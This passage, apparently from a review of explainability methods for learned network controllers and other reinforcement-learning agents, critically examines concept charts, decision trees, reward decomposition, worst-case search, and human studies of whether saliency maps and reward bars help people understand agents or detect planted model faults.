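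It is also doubtful that the 3,096 numbers came from the controllers. Three networks built by different groups for different tasks are unlikely to have representations of exactly the same size. For Gelato, Patel and colleagues describe convolutional layers with 64 and 32 filters, whose outputs feed a hidden layer of 256 neurons. The full output of any of these layers, or of several joined, contains a multiple of 32 numbers, and 3,096 is not a multiple of 32.

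Niedermayer and colleagues refer several times to embeddings generated by language models, so they may have measured the text embeddings that Agua uses for its labels. The scores would then measure how well 16 concept texts cover the variety in a language model's descriptions of streaming states. They would not show how much of Gelato's own processing the concepts capture.

### Whether concepts save work

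Patel and colleagues proposed concepts to spare operators manual work. The main text of the Agua paper reports no study with operators, and the appendix leaves a large one to future work. They also concede in their workshop paper that fidelity does not measure how useful an explanation is in practice. Whether concepts reduce operators' work therefore has to be judged from the steps that work involves.

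| Task | With the tree's path | With Agua |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the tool | Record states and run Trustee | Record states, choose concepts, have a language model describe the states, check the descriptions and train two mappings |
| Undo the scaling and line up the time steps | Needed to read the path | Needed only to check the explanation |
| Combine features into a pattern | The operator does it | Agua names a pattern, and the operator checks it |
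| Compare with another bitrate | Find a nearby path | Request a second chart and compare the two |
| Judge intent | The operator does it | The operator does it |

Agua makes a single explanation quicker to read, but it moves part of the interpretation to an earlier stage, where someone chooses which patterns to name and a language model labels the states that show them. This could be worthwhile for a team that asks hundreds of questions about one controller, but not for an operator with a single odd decision to explain. Agua's mappings must also be retrained whenever the controller is, because they take the controller's internal numbers as input and retraining changes those numbers.

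Concept charts can also need interpretation. In the 2024 workshop paper, the operator wanted a higher bitrate than the medium one Gelato had chosen, and asked the explainer which concepts would favour it. The key concept was again "Extreme Network Degradation". Taken literally, this means that Gelato would raise the bitrate if the network got much worse, which would be either a serious fault in the controller or a mistake in the surrogate. Patel and colleagues took it to mean that Gelato needed more training in bad conditions. They retrained it on recordings in which that concept was dominant, and QoE rose on slow connections while staying about the same overall. Although the retraining helped, they had guessed the remedy from the chart, much as people guess from rankings.

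The Agua paper has a stronger result of this kind. Patel and colleagues tagged each Puffer recording from 2021 and 2024 with its top three concepts and found that volatile throughput, rapidly depleting buffers and a few other conditions had become more common. They then retrained Gelato only on new recordings that the old data had represented poorly. QoE rose more steadily and ended higher than when they retrained Gelato on all the new data, even though that retraining ran for more than 10 million steps.

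This shows that concepts can help an engineer choose training data, but not that the engineer needed them, because the experiment didn't include a version retrained on recordings picked by simpler statistics, such as the level and variability of throughput. The same group had earlier rebalanced Gelato's training data by clustering it on such statistics, without using any explanation of the controller's decisions.

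## Aurora: a sending rate that swings on a steady link

*Fair-Aurora* (2026) reports that Aurora, the congestion controller, used 93 per cent of the capacity of a link whose speed kept changing, nearly 30 percentage points more than CUBIC, the hand-written default in Linux. But when Patel and colleagues tested a version of Aurora for the Agua paper, its throughput fluctuated widely even though the network seemed stable. Unlike Gelato's puzzling bitrate, this fault is a pattern over time, so an operator could inspect many of the decisions behind it without finding one that looks wrong.

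### Why single decisions reveal little

Aurora's sending rate can swing even when each adjustment is sensible. When Aurora raises its rate, packets queue at the link and latency climbs. Aurora then cuts the rate until the queue drains and latency falls, and raises it again. Delayed feedback makes the swing worse. Acknowledgements take time to return, so Aurora's newest reading reflects a rate it chose slightly earlier, and it may keep cutting after it has already cut enough.

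If Aurora decides every 10 milliseconds, it makes 1,000 decisions in ten seconds, and ranking 30 inputs for each decision gives the operator 30,000 scores. The latency gradient would probably come first in many of those rankings. The rankings could be correct and still not explain why the rate never settles. That depends on how large Aurora's rate changes are and how late they come relative to the time the queue takes to fill and drain.

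Versions of Aurora also differ in how much they can change the sending rate in one interval. Jay and colleagues chose their scaling factor to dampen oscillations. If their controller outputs −1 in every interval, it takes about 28 intervals to halve its rate, while the version in the Agua paper can halve or double its rate in one. Larger steps might widen the swings whatever the inputs are.

Patel and colleagues agree that single decisions are hard to interpret here, so they explained intervals of time instead. They ran Aurora with cross-traffic (other senders' data on the same link), chose key intervals, and averaged each concept's contribution over each one. They then marked the leading concepts on a plot of throughput. Throughput was stable when there was no sign of "volatile network conditions", fell sharply with "rapidly increasing latency", and recovered with "decreasing packet loss".

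This is much more useful than a thousand separate charts, but it doesn't require concepts. An operator could average SHAP scores over the same intervals and mark the leading inputs on the same plot. The intervals would have to be short because, as Beechey and colleagues proved, an input's scores for an action cancel out over all the states a controller visits. Concept names also add less here than they did for Gelato. Aurora's inputs already track latency and packet loss, so plotting the latency gradient and the sending ratio under the throughput curve might have shown the same sequence.

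### A tree that matched about one decision in five

Patel and colleagues also extracted a tree with Trustee, using the same 2,000 training examples and 4,000 test examples as for Agua. The full tree had a fidelity of 0.215 and the pruned tree 0.235. Agua's fidelity was 0.932 with Llama 3.3 and 0.936 with GPT-4o. The pruned tree therefore chose the same rate change as Aurora in about 940 of the 4,000 test states, and Agua with GPT-4o did so in about 3,740.

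The fidelity score is a useful warning here, because an operator has no reason to read a tree that disagrees with the controller three times out of four. It is less clear how much we can learn from the gap about features and concepts.

Part of the gap may come from the small training set. The pruned tree did slightly better than the full one, which suggests that the full tree overfitted its 2,000 examples. Patel and colleagues attribute the gap to a trade-off in which feature-based explanations need many features to be faithful, but in that case the larger tree should have done better. Sample size can't fully explain the gap, since Trustee reached 0.991 on the attack detector LUCID with only 1,000 examples. However, LUCID only chooses between two labels.

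The version of Aurora in the Agua paper picks from a fixed set of rate changes, and the fidelity measure counts only exact matches. A tree that raises the rate by 10 per cent when Aurora raises it by 20 scores no better than one that doubles the rate when Aurora halves it. The average error in the chosen rate would distinguish a tree that is roughly right from one that is far off. It would also help to include a baseline that always predicts the most common output, which the paper's appendix plots but the comparison with Trustee leaves out. If Aurora chose the same rate change in a quarter of the test states, always guessing that change would have beaten both trees.

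Trees are also poorly suited to comparing successive readings. A rule such as "cut the rate if the latest latency ratio exceeds the previous one" is simple to state, but a tree tests one input at a time against a fixed threshold. It therefore has to approximate the rule with a long series of tests.

Agua's advantage from using the controller's internal numbers may be larger here than it was for Gelato. The last hidden layer of the network that Jay and colleagues designed has 16 neurons, while Agua's eight congestion concepts, with three levels each, give 24 probabilities. If Patel and colleagues kept this design, the concepts hardly form a bottleneck, although training them on concept labels probably loses some information. Giving Trustee the same 16 numbers would show how much of the gap comes from this advantage.

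LIME and SHAP query the controller directly, so the failure of one global tree is not evidence against them.

### The diagnosis and the repair

From the marked plot, Patel and colleagues concluded that Aurora "keeps perceiving" rapidly increasing latency and therefore cuts its rate too aggressively, even when the network is stable. They describe its perception of latency as distorted and infer that it lacks context. They made four changes and retrained it:

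- They added average latency as an input.
- They lengthened the history from 10 intervals to 15.
- They lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training update moves the weights, from 0.0001 to 0.000075.
- They strengthened the entropy term, which encourages exploration.

In their plot, the new controller stays near the link's full capacity while the original swings. The repair seems to have worked on that link, but this doesn't show that the diagnosis was right, because any of the four changes could be responsible. Patel and colleagues adjusted the two training settings to help the controller learn from the richer inputs, but those settings might have produced a smoother policy without the new inputs. Even retraining with no changes might have produced one, because training involves chance. Separating the causes would take at least five more controllers, one retrained without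 changes and one with each change alone, and preferably several runs of each.

Earlier results give some reason to doubt that the longer history was what mattered. Jay and colleagues found that two intervals eventually did about as well as ten, although they trained on unchanging links with a single sender. Average latency is a more plausible remedy, but it might make the controller steadier on the link in the plot and worse on others. Jay and colleagues avoided absolute latency as an input because it varies between connections for reasons unrelated to congestion, and they wanted a controller that would work on unfamiliar links.

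The word "distorted" also needs checking. Latency may really have been rising because Aurora had raised its rate too far and filled the queue. In that case its inputs were accurate, and smaller rate changes might be a better remedy than more context. Comparing the concept with the latency measured at the same moments would help determine whether the inputs were distorted.

Noise can also distort the latency ratio. Jay and colleagues found that Aurora performed poorly on links with 1 millisecond of latency, because packet processing in their emulator added about 1 millisecond of noise that was absent in training. An extra millisecond doubles the ratio on such a link, from 1 to 2, but raises it only to 1.02 on a link with 50 milliseconds of latency, the shortest used in training.

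Competing traffic may also cause the swings. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) describes Aurora's original training set-up as one sender on one link with mostly low congestion. If Patel and colleagues trained the controller they tested in the same way, competing traffic may have been unfamiliar to it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021), two Aurora senders in a simulated data centre never settled on stable rates. The researchers suspected that each sender had too little information about the network and that the other's behaviour kept changing. If competing traffic is the cause, the remedy is to include it in training, which neither a ranking nor a concept chart would suggest directly.

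### Explaining an action by its consequences

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that Agua does not capture the loop in which the controller changes the network and the network changes the controller's next inputs. An earlier tool from the same group deals with part of that loop. Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024), in *CrystalBox*, explain an action by the rewards that are likely to follow it, divided into the components of the reward. For Aurora, the expected total is

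Q(s, a) = Q_throughput(s, a) + Q_latency(s, a) + Q_loss(s, a)

where Q has the same meaning as in Metis, the expected total if the controller takes action a in state s and then returns to its usual policy. Each part covers one component of the reward.

Suppose Aurora cuts its rate when the operator expected it to hold steady, and the predictions are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Action | Throughput | Latency | Loss | Total |
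|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the rate | 3,400 | −300 | −100 | 3,000 |
| Hold the rate | 4,000 | −900 | −600 | 2,500 |

Holding would earn 600 more points for throughput but lose 600 more to latency and 500 more to packet loss. This comparison addresses why the controller chose one action over another, using quantities that network operators already monitor. In a study of a strategy game, researchers tested whether 124 participants read such comparisons correctly.

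Nobody can compute these totals exactly, because they depend on future network conditions. CrystalBox trains a neural network to predict each component, using data from a simulator that replays recorded conditions and logs the rewards that follow each action. In some replays the controller chooses every action, while others start with a different action so that the predictor also learns about alternatives. The predictor's inputs are the action and the numbers that the controller computes internally from the state. The controller stays unchanged while the predictor is trained. Training the two together did not improve the predictor, and giving the predictor more weight made the controller worse.

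Patel and colleagues measured fidelity as the squared error between the predicted rewards and those that followed in recordings not used for training, so their results can't be compared with Agua's 0.936. They tested CrystalBox against two ways of sampling possible futures, one from recordings picked at random and the other from recordings similar to current conditions. CrystalBox had the lowest error on every component, for both Aurora and a video controller, and for both the chosen actions and the alternatives. It took under 10 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 50 to 250 for sampling.

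The comparison between CrystalBox and LIME's feature rankings used video streaming, not Aurora. The controller chose medium quality in one state and high quality in another with a similar history. LIME listed recent download times, chunk sizes and the buffer as the top features for both bitrates in both states. CrystalBox predicted that high quality would lead to stalls in the first state but not in the second, which explains the different choices much better.

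The example shows what a list of top features lacks, but it tests only one attribution method on two states the researchers chose. They only hypothesize that other methods would fail too. They compared which features ranked highest. Subtracting LIME's weights for one bitrate from its weights for the other might have revealed a difference. CrystalBox's explanation is also incomplete, because it doesn't identify what in the first state made stalls likely. A ranking of inputs for the predicted stalls could help with that, and Patel and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in future work.

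CrystalBox has three limitations in explaining Aurora's swings. Its predictions describe what tends to follow an action, but Aurora doesn't use them to choose actions, so if holding the rate had the higher total in the table, the operator would have found a mistake but not the reason for it. The predictions also assume that Aurora returns to its usual policy after one step, so "hold the rate" means holding it once and then swinging again. Aurora's reward has no penalty for changing the rate, so unsteadiness shows up only through its effects on throughput, latency and loss.

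Looking at many decisions together would avoid some of these problems. Patel and colleagues did this for a video controller that lowered its bitrate in seemingly good conditions. For each drop, they compared the predictions for the lower bitrate with those for keeping the last one and recorded which component differed most. With a weight of 100 on stalls, stalling was usually the main reason for a drop. With weights of 25 and 10, the controller dropped the bitrate less often, and stalling was less often the main reason. The same count over Aurora's rate cuts could show whether the latency penalty causes them.

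The predictions can also serve as alarms for large drops in performance. In video streaming, CrystalBox caught most quality drops and long stalls with few false alarms. The sampling methods were better at detecting large quality changes, but they raised more false alarms and missed every long stall. An operator could use such an alarm without knowing why the controller was about to do badly.

### Searching for failures without explaining them

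In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) go further and search for bad outcomes before anyone has noticed a fault. They did not test Aurora; their three controllers were Pensieve, the congestion controller Sage, and Park, which distributes jobs among servers.

Searching for the lowest reward would mostly turn up broken networks where no controller could succeed. Hè and colleagues therefore search for the largest *regret*:

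regret(e) = reward of the best reference policy in e − reward of the controller in e

Here e is a scenario, a sequence of network conditions within limits the operator sets. For Sage, the reference is whichever of three hand-written methods (BBR, CUBIC and NewReno) does best in that scenario. A second learning algorithm chooses conditions step by step and is rewarded for widening the gap. The search requires neither access to the controller's weights nor a ranking of its inputs.

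| Controller | Gap on ordinary recordings | Largest gap from another search method | Gap from regret search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 1.7% | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Park | 0.3% | 7.1% | 43.5% |

The values are averages over the scenarios each method found. Hè and colleagues prove that the regret they find falls short of the true worst case by at most the search error plus the reference error. The size of those errors is unknown, so an operator can conclude only that a gap at least this large exists.

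For Pensieve, they report the gap on a logarithmic scale: 4.84 for regret search, 4.00 for random search, and 1.29 for Indago, which uses saliency gradients from a model trained to predict failures. On the original scale, random search found gaps about 500 times as large as Indago's. The gradients come from the failure predictor, not from Pensieve, so this result doesn't test saliency maps as explanations, but it doesn't support using them to find failures either.

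The Pensieve scenarios are less realistic than the others. The reference knows the bandwidth for the next few chunks in advance, which no real controller does. One scenario includes a bandwidth of 0.001 megabits per second, at which a four-second chunk takes 20 minutes to download even at the lowest bitrate. Some of the gap between Pensieve and the reference is therefore unavoidable and not worth an operator's time.

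Sage's failure is closer to Aurora's. When the link's capacity fell from 150 to 5 megabits per second, Sage cut its congestion window, the amount of data it allows in transit, from 261 packets to 11. It then recovered slowly. After the longest slow period, BBR was back above 1,000 packets within 0.95 seconds, while Sage took 1.85 seconds to pass 100.

As Hè and colleagues point out, such a scenario shows that a controller did badly over a whole episode but not which decisions were to blame. To find those decisions, they compare each of the controller's choices with the successful reference's and label risky states "back off" or "push harder". A program then turns the labels into threshold rules. One rule makes Sage send slightly faster when packet loss has just surged but delay is low and the delivery rate is in its bottom tenth. Like Trustee's branches, these rules test individual inputs,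 but they describe when to correct the controller instead of how it reaches its decisions.

After three rounds of searching and adding rules, Sage's average gap in newly found scenarios fell from 63.8 to 3.8 per cent. The first set of rules also reduced its gap on ordinary recordings by a third, whereas retraining made that gap up to 15 times as large. Each new search ran against the corrected controller, so it could find failures the previous rules had missed. The Agua paper's evidence for Aurora's repair is a single plot of the old and new controllers, and it reports no comparable test.

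## A strategy-game agent explained to 124 people

Splitting an expected reward into its components lets an operator compare two actions clearly, but seeing the comparison doesn't necessarily help people understand the controller. Testing whether it does requires experiments with people and a definition of understanding. Someone may feel well informed by an explanation but fail to predict the agent's next action, or predict its ordinary actions correctly but miss a fault. An operator who has to repair a controller mostly needs to find faults, which is hard to study because researchers need a model whose fault they already know.

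Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested reward components and saliency maps on 124 people (*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 2019). Their longer account of the same experiment, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds the participants' ratings of their workload.

### The game and the four groups

The researchers built their own strategy game because commercial ones offer so many possible actions that viewers notice different events. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map, with one object in each quadrant. The objects are forts, tanks, towns and cities, some friendly and some hostile, and the agent has to attack one of them. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its friends suffer damage. In its first decision, it attacked an enemy fort, earning 21 points for damaging the fort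 and 100 for destroying it. After each kill, the tank moves to a new map with its remaining health. The task ends when the tank dies.

The score combines six types of reward, such as damage to an enemy fort or the destruction of a friendly one. A separate neural network for each type estimates how much of that reward would follow each attack, and the agent picks the attack with the highest total. The reward bars show these estimates, 24 in all for the four possible attacks. Unlike CrystalBox's predictions, these estimates determine the agent's choice.

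To make the saliency maps, the researchers changed one object at a time, for example by turning an enemy into a friend or altering its health by 30 per cent, and recorded how much an estimate changed. Each estimate has five maps, covering health, size, tanks, friend or enemy, and city or fort. The tutorial told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". Atrey and colleagues had found the same assumption behind all 46 claims they reviewed.

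The control group saw only the agent's moves and the score. Of the other three groups, one also saw saliency maps, one also saw reward bars, and one saw both. The participants came from Oregon State University. The researchers excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course, but 97 of the 124 participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours.

Everyone worked through the same 14 decisions. For each one, they predicted which object the agent would attack and gave a reason, then saw the actual move and their group's explanation of it. The predictions therefore tested what people had learned from earlier explanations. They had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent made its decisions.

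### Better descriptions and a fault that few noticed

The researchers scored these descriptions against four ideas, worth 25 points each:

- The agent acts consistently.
- It tries to maximize its score.
- It attacks enemies rather than friends.
- It prefers large, healthy targets.

Participants could earn small bonuses for subtler observations and lose a few points for misconceptions. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the answers, with 90.2 per cent agreement, and one of them coded the rest. The four ideas were the ones the designers wanted the agent to follow, so a high score shows that a participant's description matches the designers' intentions. It doesn't show that the participant could tell where the agent departed from those intentions.

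The table gives the main comparisons. F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them, and p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect.

| Comparison of description scores | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 8.37 | 0.005 |
| Everyone with reward bars against everyone without | 6.45 | 0.012 |
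| Everyone with saliency maps against everyone without | 3.00 | 0.086 |

Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the control group. The published figures imply a gap of about 23 points, nearly the value of one of the four ideas. The other two comparisons include that group among the people who saw the explanation being tested, so they don't measure the effect of either explanation alone.

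People who saw only saliency maps had one row of them, for the chosen action, while people who saw both maps and bars had four rows, a difference the longer paper acknowledges. The second group's higher scores may therefore come partly from more detailed maps rather than from combining maps with bars.

The two explanations also drew attention to different things. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tried to maximize its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Saliency maps seem to have helped people notice that the agent became reckless when it was about to die, since 10 of the 15 who mentioned this had seen them.

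The agent also had an unintended fault, which Anderson and colleagues call "paranoia". During training, it sometimes attacked at random to explore, and some of those attacks hit its friends. Its estimates took these accidents into account. The random attacks stopped after training, but the agent still predicted heavy losses from harming friends, even when considering an attack on an enemy.

Eight people described the fault, and all of them had seen reward bars. People were unlikely to discover it from the play alone, because the agent apparently never attacked a friend when it had another option. This is good evidence that the bars can reveal a fault in an agent's predictions. But roughly 60 people saw the bars, and about seven in eight did not mention the fault. Some may have noticed it without writing about it, since the closing question asked how the agent worked, not what was wrong with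 it. The researchers asked about misbehaviour after each decision, which would have been a more direct test, but their published results don't cover those answers.

### Predicting the next attack

Better descriptions did not lead to consistently better predictions. With four objects to choose from, guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and there was no evidence that any group improved over the 14 decisions.

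Reward bars helped participants predict one of the agent's odd habits, ignoring enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy on the map. The two groups that saw reward bars made the most accurate predictions in all three situations with an enemy tank. None of the six reward types concerns enemy tanks, so the bars probably showed little to gain from attacking one. But in one of these situations, 77 per cent of all participants predicted the agent's decision wrongly. Many expected it to attack the tank because the tank was weak or threatened a friendly city.

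Everyone who saw only reward bars was wrong at the tenth decision. The agent's own health may have been the deciding factor, and the saliency maps gave some indication of how much it mattered. The group that saw both explanations did best, but no better than guessing.

In three other decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the control group the most accurate. In one of them, a control participant correctly picked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations considered the agent's health, then which objects were friends or enemies, then a supposed preference for healthy enemies, and picked the wrong object.

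Many people with reward bars predicted the agent's move by imagining what the bars would look like afterwards. The group with only reward bars referred to the current game state significantly less often than the other groups. Anderson and colleagues could not tell whether this way of reasoning improved predictions overall. An operator might similarly learn to anticipate an explanation tool's output and pay less attention to the network.

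### The time and effort of reading both

The group with both explanations ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The researchers also estimated this group's decision times by adding the extra time that people had spent on maps alone and on bars alone to the control group's time. The group took longer than estimated at every decision. However, the estimate allows for only one row of maps, so the group may have spent some of the time beyond the estimate on the additional rows.

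Participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with 21-point scales. People who saw reward bars, with or without maps, reported significantly more mental demand than people who saw only maps, by about half a standard deviation (p = 0.007). People who saw both also felt more pressed for time than the separate effects of maps and bars would predict, and one of them called the task "confusing all around".

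The explanation that produced the best descriptions also took the most effort to read. Eight minutes per decision might be acceptable for investigating a single strange choice by Gelato, but nobody could read Aurora's decisions at that pace. Anderson and colleagues suggest providing explanations on request, since at least 75 per cent of the control group predicted four of the decisions correctly without any.

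### Which moments to explain

Anderson and colleagues chose the 14 decisions for their participants, but an operator with thousands of recorded decisions must choose which to examine. Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested how much the choice of decisions matters compared with adding saliency maps in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*. They recruited 133 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

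The participants studied three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One had trained on the normal game score, another received rewards only for eating power pills, and the third lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. A summary video of each agent showed five moments of play, with ten steps before and after each. Two of the four groups of participants saw moments typical of what the agent encountered. For the other two, a program called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV picked varied moments in which the agent's choice of action made a large difference to the reward it predicted. One group of each kind also saw saliency maps laid over the video.

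Participants described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to it. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play for them. Because the researchers knew the agents' average scores, this choice showed whether people trusted the better player. Participants then rated their satisfaction with the explanations, which measures how informed they felt.

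People who saw the selected moments identified the important objects significantly better and were more satisfied. Without saliency maps, they were also significantly better at choosing between agents.

Adding saliency maps made no significant difference on any measure. The trends were that strategy descriptions were somewhat better when maps accompanied the selected moments, and choices between agents were somewhat better when maps accompanied the typical ones. The descriptions suggest that maps helped people realize how much the agent relied on Pac-Man's position. The summaries were more useful for working out the agent's goals, such as eating power pills.

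Most participants did not mention the saliency maps when they explained their answers. One participant did not know whether to prefer an AI that "looked" around more or one that focused on a small area. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) cites these disappointing results as its reason for pairing summaries with reward components instead of saliency maps.

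Other studies are more favourable to maps, but some of their tests are easier. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants judged whether saliency maps matched a clip of Pac-Man they had just watched. Their accuracy rose from 56.5 per cent in the first half of the trials to 65.5 per cent in the second. This shows that people can learn to read such maps, but it doesn't show that the maps help them find faults. Participants also had to explain the agent's behaviour and predict its next action.

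*Explain Your Move* (2019), which introduced the SARFA method, reports that its maps are easier to interpret than those of earlier methods, based on chess studies with people. A map that is easier to interpret can still be of little use to someone looking for a fault.

### Faults planted in image classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested fault-finding directly by building faults into models. These models classify one image at a time, and their output does not affect the next input, so the results apply to learned controllers only indirectly.

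The researchers first checked whether the attributions revealed each fault. They compared maps using a similarity index that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones.

| Planted fault | What the attributions showed |
|---|---|
| Every bird has a sky background and every dog a bamboo forest | High scores on the background, as they should |
| 10 per cent of the training labels are wrong | Maps much like those from a correctly labelled model (similarity 0.73 to 0.99) |
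| Random numbers replace trained weights, starting at the output end | Hardly any change for guided backpropagation and several related methods |
| The model receives a kind of image absent from its training | In some cases, maps that resembled those from a suitable model |

The unfamiliar images also show that comparing maps by eye can mislead. When the researchers gave pictures of clothing to a model trained on handwritten digits, its gradient maps had a similarity of 0.70 with those from a model trained on clothing. But the two rankings of pixels were practically unrelated, with a correlation of only 0.001. Someone who only looked at the maps might conclude that the models used the same evidence.

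In the second part of the study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with a model's predicted breeds and attribution maps, then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median rating for a sound model was 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture) and 3 with Integrated Gradients.

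Participants firmly rejected the models with wrong training labels, random weights or unfamiliar breeds. They mostly cited the models' wrong predictions as their reason, and seldom the maps. With wrong training labels, for instance, the median ratings were 1, 2 and 1, even though the maps hardly revealed the fault.

The background shortcut produced the opposite result. The maps showed the shortcut, and most participants said the highlighted area was not what they had expected. Yet their ratings varied widely, with medians of 2, 2 and 3. Some people still recommended the model, so noticing something odd on a map was evidently not enough for everyone to reject it.

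Adebayo and colleagues caution that participants may have relied on the predictions because they could recognize the breeds themselves. The operator of a learned controller usually has no correct answer to check against, so they might give more attention to a ranking, whether or not that attention is warranted.

### Looking for a fault without knowing what it is

The background shortcut was easy to recognize once someone saw the highlighted area. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) later asked, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, whether explanations help people who don't know what shortcut to look for. They trained image classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on pictures of dogs, and added an artificial clue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the images of a single class. They counted a model as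 faulty if adding the clue to other images made it predict that class more than 85 per cent of the time.

When an image contained the tag, attribution maps from the faulty models usually highlighted it. For plain gradients on hand X-rays, the similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag was 0.65 for faulty models and 0.56 for sound models, which did not rely on the tag. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily reject a sound model. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

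The maps were less helpful on images without the tag, where they had nothing to highlight. On such images, maps from faulty and sound models had similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. By the paper's rule of thumb, that is fairly weak similarity, so the maps did differ, but the difference is of little use to an engineer who has no sound model for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and argues that some explanations may be effective after all.

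The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user has defined. When the tag and the stripes were among the defined concepts, TCAV detected them with fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. It had difficulty detecting the blur even when that was included. If the shortcut was not on the list, the scores for the other concepts did not reveal it. Agua has the same weakness because its list of concepts is fixed.

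Finally, 200 people rated dog-breed models on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw TCAV scores, and some saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

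| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The control group's rating of 4 for the faulty model directly measures misplaced trust. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning, because participants did not clearly reject the faulty model. This is a strict standard. Even then, people with SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, while the control group rated both the same. These explanations therefore reduced misplaced trust somewhat, but a median of 3 would probably not stop a company from using the model.

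Warning participants that a shortcut was possible helped only those with TCAV scores, whose median rating of the faulty model fell to 2. With SmoothGrad maps, the rating stayed at 3. In the traffic studies, engineers checked suspicious fields against the recordings and retrained the models, which a participant who sees a few pictures and maps cannot do.

### Students, crowd workers and operators

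None of these studies recruited people who run the system studied. Operators of a power grid or a video service would know how their equipment normally behaves far better than most participants knew these models. Hickling and colleagues make a similar point by comparing someone who oversees a production line with a member of the public in a self-driving car.

The results could therefore be stronger or weaker for operators. In the strategy-game study, a background in gaming or engineering was associated with better descriptions among people who saw no explanation or only saliency maps, but made little difference among those who saw reward bars. The bars may have made up for missing knowledge, in which case experienced operators would gain less from them. But operators might also recognize a fault in the bars that students overlooked.

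Researchers in this field have long complained that explanations are rarely tested with people. Hickling and colleagues describe a 2021 review in which Wells and Bednarz examined 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning. The review found little testing and judged that many explanations gave too much information. Anderson and colleagues' measurements of time and workload support the second criticism.

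The studies also did not test diagnosis. Adebayo and colleagues' participants had to decide whether to recommend a model, and a tester can reject a model for its wrong labels without working out what caused them. Anderson and colleagues timed each decision, but not how long people took to trace a fault to its cause. To test whether a ranking helps network operators diagnose Aurora's swings, researchers could give one group the ranking and another only plots of throughput and latency. They could then compare how long each group took to find a planted cause, and how often each blamed a controller that was working properly.
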